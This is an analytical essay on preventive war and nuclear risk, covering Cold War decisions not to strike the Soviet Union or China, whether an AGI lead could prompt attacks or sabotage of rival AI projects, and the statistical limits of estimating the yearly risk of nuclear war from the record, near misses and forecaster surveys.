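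In a September 1953 memo to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower also wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. The next year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider deliberately provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. Eisenhower decided against this, and by early 1955 official policy rejected preventive war.

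The formula helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1950, when it had about 300 bombs and the Soviets had only about five. That April, a policy paper known as NSC 68 estimated that an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe. So p was lower than the American lead in bombs suggests, and c was already high. The value of winning was also doubtful. In 1954 Eisenhower asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left a ruined country without a government from the Elbe to Vladivostok. NSC 68 also said that most Americans would find a preventive war unacceptable, which the formula does not take into account.

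Being overtaken also did less harm than the formula assumes. In the model, Blue can extract concessions until Red would do just as well by fighting. But Soviet bombs made war more destructive for both sides, so Moscow couldn't use them to take whatever it wanted. The United States lost its ability to win a nuclear war without heavy losses, but it still kept West Berlin.

### China's first bomb

In the early 1960s President Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China a grave danger, although China was much weaker than the United States. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, had instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials went on studying air strikes and sabotage, but on 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack and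 said they would rather let China test a bomb. China tested one on 16 October.

China had no nuclear weapons, so fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation can't explain this decision. A State Department study had concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks of attacking. An attack might also have missed hidden plants and only delayed the programme. In the formula's terms, Δ was small and an attack would not have secured the prize.

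Two decisions by one country are weak evidence, and other governments have chosen differently. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. No country has yet made a comparable attack on one that could retaliate with a large nuclear force.

### Would a lead in AI open a window?

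Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI could create a stronger motive to attack than the first atomic bombs did. They focus on superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because it could speed up every later military invention. They think it could give a country "subnuclear dominance", the ability to defeat its rivals in most ways while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. It could also give a country a "strategic monopoly", which would remove those deterrents too, for instance by finding every hidden launcher or stopping every missile.

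Only the second kind changes the formula's result much, and it affects the two sides differently. Suppose Red expects Blue to gain a strategic monopoly soon. Blue can still retaliate today with its existing weapons, so Red would lose 10 a period by attacking. Red would gain by attacking only if it expected life under Blue's dominance to be worse than a nuclear war. Leaders who expected to lose power and perhaps their lives might think so, even if most citizens did not.

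If Blue already has the monopoly, it no longer has to fear retaliation. Its losses from a war could fall from 10 towards 0.2, and even a small expected decline would then be a reason to stop Red from catching up.

This fits the main finding of *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025). They judge that a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks, is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. This is an informed judgement based on three scenarios, not a measured rate.

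Fearon doubts that such a monopoly is possible. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to let its owner invade or disarm a nuclear power. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet a few nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. He writes that conflict between major powers before 1945 was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk, and the weaker side may bid higher because it cares more. He adds that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, so AI couldn't give a leader reliable odds of success.

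*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's 1995 theory to argue nearly the opposite, that there is a significant risk of war before superintelligence arrives. Both works apply the same logic but differ on how large the shift in power would be.

A lead would also have to last long enough to be useful. In 2026 the best American AI models were only months ahead of China's. According to Lawfare, AI capabilities will probably spread even faster than the advanced weapons of the past, so a temporary lead will bring little reward. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Washington research centre CNAS, adds that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. Factories and missiles take years to build, though superintelligence might shorten that time.

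On the evidence so far, Fearon has the better case about what AI could do to a well-protected nuclear force. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the same collection. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a series of exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Despite his doubts about dominance, Jacob Stokes, writing for CNAS, recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and he includes strikes on Chinese data centres among the options to study.

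### Sabotage as a cheaper attack

A state that fears falling behind could sabotage its rival's AI project instead of starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do this to any project that seems likely to make one country dominant, first by secretly degrading the AI's training, then by open cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argue that it already exists. If every country expects sabotage, none will try for a monopoly.

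This is close to Debs and Monteiro's result and has the same weakness. It works only if each rival can see what the other is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show how good the software inside is. A government might therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack an ordinary project.

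Rivals must also be able to damage each other's AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if these projects become well protected against cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals will be able to threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Data centres are vulnerable to bombing. Iran hit Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war.

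*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists earlier cases of sabotage, including Allied operations against Germany's atomic programme in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. None of these led to nuclear war, but Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea had far fewer than China has now.

Sabotage may still look attractive because it would do the attacker so much less harm than war. Suppose that a country that fell behind would lose 0.2 of the prize in every later period, or 1.8 in all when δ is 0.9. Sabotage with a 50% chance of preventing that loss is worth 0.9. If a nuclear war would mean a total loss of 100, sabotage is worthwhile as long as its chance of causing one is below 0.9%. A government might well believe that the risk from a single cyberattack is that low. But ten attacks, each with a 0.9% risk, would together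 carry about a 9% chance of nuclear war.

Karl Mueller adds that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Even retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race, because it may willingly accept damage to its own AI projects if its rival's suffer more. He suggests spreading out AI facilities and making them easier to repair, so that sabotage achieves less. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise put resilience ahead of winning the race.

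China may also have a better option than attacking. Mueller thinks its leaders might let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to apply them faster. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to do much the same if China gets there first. A government with this plan would have little reason to destroy its rival's data centres, because it would need them to produce the technology it meant to copy.

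## Can anyone measure the change in probability?

A government that weighs sabotage or a first strike against the danger of nuclear war needs some idea of how likely that war is. Nuclear powers have not fought a nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, but we can rule out only high estimates from this record. If the yearly risk had been constant and above about 3.6%, the chance of 81 years without such a war would have been less than 5%, so we can reject a risk that high by the usual statistical standard. Counting only from 1949, when a second country tested a bomb, raises the limit to about 3.8%.

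| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 3% |
| 1% | 44% | 26% |
| 2% | 19% | 45% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 67% |

A yearly risk of 0.1% fits the record better than one of 2%, but only by about five to one, so both remain possible.

A change in the risk is even harder to detect. Suppose new weapons raised the annual risk of nuclear war from 1% to 2%. Over 30 years, the chance of nuclear war would be 45% instead of 26%. But each year without nuclear war is only about 1% more likely if the risk is 1% than if it is 2%. It would take about 295 more such years for the evidence to favour 1% over 2% by 20 to 1, and even if the risk had stayed at 1%, the chance of that many would be only about 5%. A nuclear war next year would not settle the question either, because it would be only twice as likely at 2% as at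 1%.

Whether the longer record of global wars shows a change in risk depends on the starting date. From 1815 to 1945 there were two world wars, a rate of about 1.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of going the next 81 years without a third was 28%, so its absence would not be very surprising. If we count from 1900 instead, the rate was about 4.4% a year and the chance was only 2.5%, which suggests that the risk fell after 1945.

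### The survivors' problem

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study the record. Anyone studying it will therefore find no such war, whether the yearly risk was 0.1% or 2%, so on this view the absence of one is no evidence of how high the risk was.

If a nuclear war would leave some survivors, 81 years without one still suggest a low risk, but less strongly. Suppose a tenth as many people would be alive after a war to ask about the risk. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, about 99% of all the people who might ask would look back on 81 years of peace, compared with about 71% at a yearly risk of 2%. The evidence then favors the lower risk by about 1.4 to 1, down from about 5 to 1.

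One reply is that the people asking the question should also count their own existence as evidence. They were more likely to be here if the risk was low, and including this restores the original 5 to 1. The problem is also smaller for limited wars, because a conflict with a few nuclear explosions would have left nearly everyone alive to remember it. No such conflict has happened since 1945.

### Learning from near misses

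Researchers can get more from the record by studying events that could have led to nuclear war but did not. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares this to the safety of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Concorde had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Engineers could have seen the danger earlier, because Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank.

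Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. He thinks 10% is too high because the world would have been extraordinarily lucky to avoid such a war since 1955. He thinks 0.1% is too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a nuclear war became likely. The world would face about 15 crises as grave as the Cuban missile crisis in that time if they continued at the rate of one every 66 years.

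The lower limit therefore depends on how dangerous such a crisis is, and the people in charge in 1962 disagreed about that. Kennedy's speechwriter recalled that the president put the odds of war between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If Kennedy's lower figure applies to nuclear war, at least one of the 15 crises would almost certainly lead to it, compared with a 14% chance at Bundy's odds.

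Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, grants that even the upper limit of 10% might need to be reconsidered if the world has simply been lucky, as Robert McNamara believed.

### A model of false alarms

Engineers often estimate the risk of a rare accident with a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that would have to occur together. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used a fault tree to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They combined the rate of false alarms, the chance of a crisis, the time officers need to dismiss an alarm and the chance that leaders would respond by launching. They ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

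The average result was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. The average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3% under the assumption that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times.

The range is wide partly because nobody knows how likely leaders are to launch in response to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. Their formula for events that have never happened starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. For a single alarm without a launch, it gives an average launch probability of one in three, a figure that comes almost entirely from the starting assumption.

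The data on alarms are also old. They come from the United States in 1977–1983, when officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to check possible signs of a missile launch. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are too high, but they left out many ways a war could start by mistake.

Their average of 2% for nuclear war caused by false alarms between two countries is twice Hellman's 1% for full-scale nuclear war from any cause. The two figures can't both be right, because Hellman's should already include war caused by false alarms, but the ranges around them overlap.

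### Asking forecasters

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers to the main question, which was how likely it is that by 2045 nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

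The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A separate group of 401 members of the public gave a median of 10%. All three groups answered the same question, and their answers convert to yearly rates of about 0.25% for experts, 0.05% for superforecasters and 0.5% for the public. Experts also disagreed with each other. The middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%.

Those who gave high figures pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, new military technologies and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low figures stressed that deterrence had worked since 1945. Some of them also thought that killing 10 million people would require attacks on major cities, which they considered unlikely.

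Superforecasters have a better record than most people, but Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. Scores also help little with very rare events. In every peaceful year, a forecaster who puts the annual risk of war at 0.1% will outscore one who puts it at 1%. If the true annual risk is 1%, about 90% of decades will be peaceful, so the less accurate forecaster will usually have the higher score after ten years.

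After Russia invaded Ukraine, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* combined several forecasters' estimates and put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, similar to their estimate of the yearly risk during the Cold War. The forecasters thought nuclear escalation was most likely to come from an accident or false alarm. This is evidence against the view that the risk was already far higher in 2022 than during the Cold War, but the Cold War figure is a judgement that nobody can check.

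Online platforms such as Metaculus collect forecasts on many subjects and score them later. They can be more useful for questions that will be resolved sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes using Metaculus's professional forecasters to judge the prospects of agreements that would build trust over AI in nuclear command, rather than the chance of war.

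### Why experts disagree by so much

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) reports on three workshops about imaginary crises, set in 2029, between the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The 36 participants estimated the chance that it would cross each of six thresholds, such as 100 further deaths, a nuclear alert and the use of a nuclear weapon in the region.

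Kwong and colleagues call the uncertainty in the participants' answers extraordinary. Participants disagreed about the most likely route to nuclear war, how much the original cause of a crisis would matter later and, to a lesser extent, whether leaders could stop a war after the first nuclear explosion.

Multiplication makes such disagreements larger. If one person gives each of six steps a 50% chance and another gives each a 20% chance, their estimates for the whole sequence are 1.6% and 0.006%, about 240 times apart. Kwong and colleagues mention that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the next month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

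Leaders still act on such numbers. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded his troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew before that happened, so the forecast was never tested.

### Surveys about world war

Most of these estimates concern nuclear war, not global war. The Atlantic Council's yearly survey comes closer because it covers a conflict among great powers on several fronts. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of 447 respondents expected another world war within ten years. Of those, 43% thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the nearby seas, and 25% in Eastern Europe. Of all respondents, 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon in that period.

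These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities of war. If 40% of respondents think a world war is 51% likely and the rest think it is 1% likely, the average estimate is 21%. If 40% think it is 90% likely and the rest think it is 45% likely, the average is 63%. In both cases, 40% of respondents would say they expect a world war.

Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) surveyed people from the council's own network, about half of them American. The share expecting a world war had changed little since the survey first asked a year earlier, when Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) also reported about 40%. Over two years, though, the share expecting China to try to take Taiwan by force rose from 50% to 70%.

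| Source | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | Each year | About 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | Each year | Average 2%, median 0.9% |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | Full-scale nuclear war | Beginning in 2022 | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people | By 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% |
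| Aylward and colleagues | World war | Within ten years | More than 40% of respondents expect it |

Comparing surveys from different decades is unreliable because they may ask about different events. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or about 0.7% a year. The experts surveyed in 2024 gave about 0.25% a year, but they were estimating the chance of more than 10 million deaths. The 1997 question covered the use of even a single weapon, so the lower figure in 2024 is not evidence that experts think the risk has fallen.

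### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known measure of danger is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created in 1947. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin's Science and Security Board set the clock closer to midnight than ever before. The board chooses the time by discussion, in consultation with a group that includes eight Nobel laureates. It considers climate change, biological threats and AI as well as nuclear weapons.

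The Doomsday Clock represents a judgement, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets it, calls it a metaphor. It has no formula linking seconds to a probability, and it isn't tied to a single defined event or time period. Moving it from 89 seconds to 85 does not mean that nuclear war became 4% more likely. The Clock stood at seven minutes during the Cuban missile crisis, so if the minutes measured risk, October 1962 would have been far safer than today. The board's reasons are more informative than the time it chooses. In 2026 they included the end of New START and the use of AI in the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces.

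### Can anyone separate the weapons from the politics?

None of these estimates gives a separate figure for hypersonic weapons. Barrett and colleagues came closest by testing the effect of missile flight times. They supposed that American and Russian missile submarines stayed far enough from each other's coasts that their missiles would take as long to arrive as intercontinental ones. The median yearly risk of a launch after a false alarm fell from 0.9% to 0.5% if one country moved its submarines, and to 0.3% if both did.

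By the same logic, a weapon that shortened decision time would raise the risk. But the result follows partly from the model's assumption that officers dismiss more false alarms when they have more time. Long-range gliders also arrive no sooner than missiles from nearby submarines, so the model gives little reason to expect a large increase from them.

The best attempt to measure this for AI is a question in the survey by Williams and colleagues. They asked about a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on how to assess AI in nuclear command systems and stop using high-risk AI there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. Participants had to count only the policy's own effects, not what an agreement would reveal about relations between the countries.

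That instruction separates AI from politics unusually well, but the answers measure the value of one policy, not the total effect of AI, which could also speed up conventional fighting or help officers dismiss false alarms. The same survey gives little support to Bracken's fear that AI will expose hidden forces, since the median participant would not change the forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect.

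Political events had larger effects on the forecasts. The median expert put the chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030 at 25%, and would more than double the forecast of nuclear catastrophe if that happened. Comparing this effect with that of the AI policy is not fair, though, because an invasion would also reveal how much risk Chinese leaders were willing to take.

If AI raised the yearly risk of global war by 20%, say from 1% to 1.2%, the historical record could not confirm it. It would take nearly 1,500 years without a global war for the evidence to favour 1% over 1.2% by 20 to 1.

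Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to examine methods for analyzing the risk of nuclear war. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that it is unclear whether the overall risk is rising or falling. Uncertainty has grown, however, as powerful technologies have spread and nuclear competition now involves more than two main powers. A follow-up with the same title (2024) adds that a reliable analysis needs a realistic and, in principle, complete description of the ways the present could lead to war. This is especially hard for new technologies, whose failures nobody has yet seen.

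The National Academies suggest that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones. The survey by Williams and colleagues supports this. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differed fivefold, but 89% of the experts and 95% of the superforecasters thought a secure crisis hotline linking all nuclear-armed states would reduce that chance.
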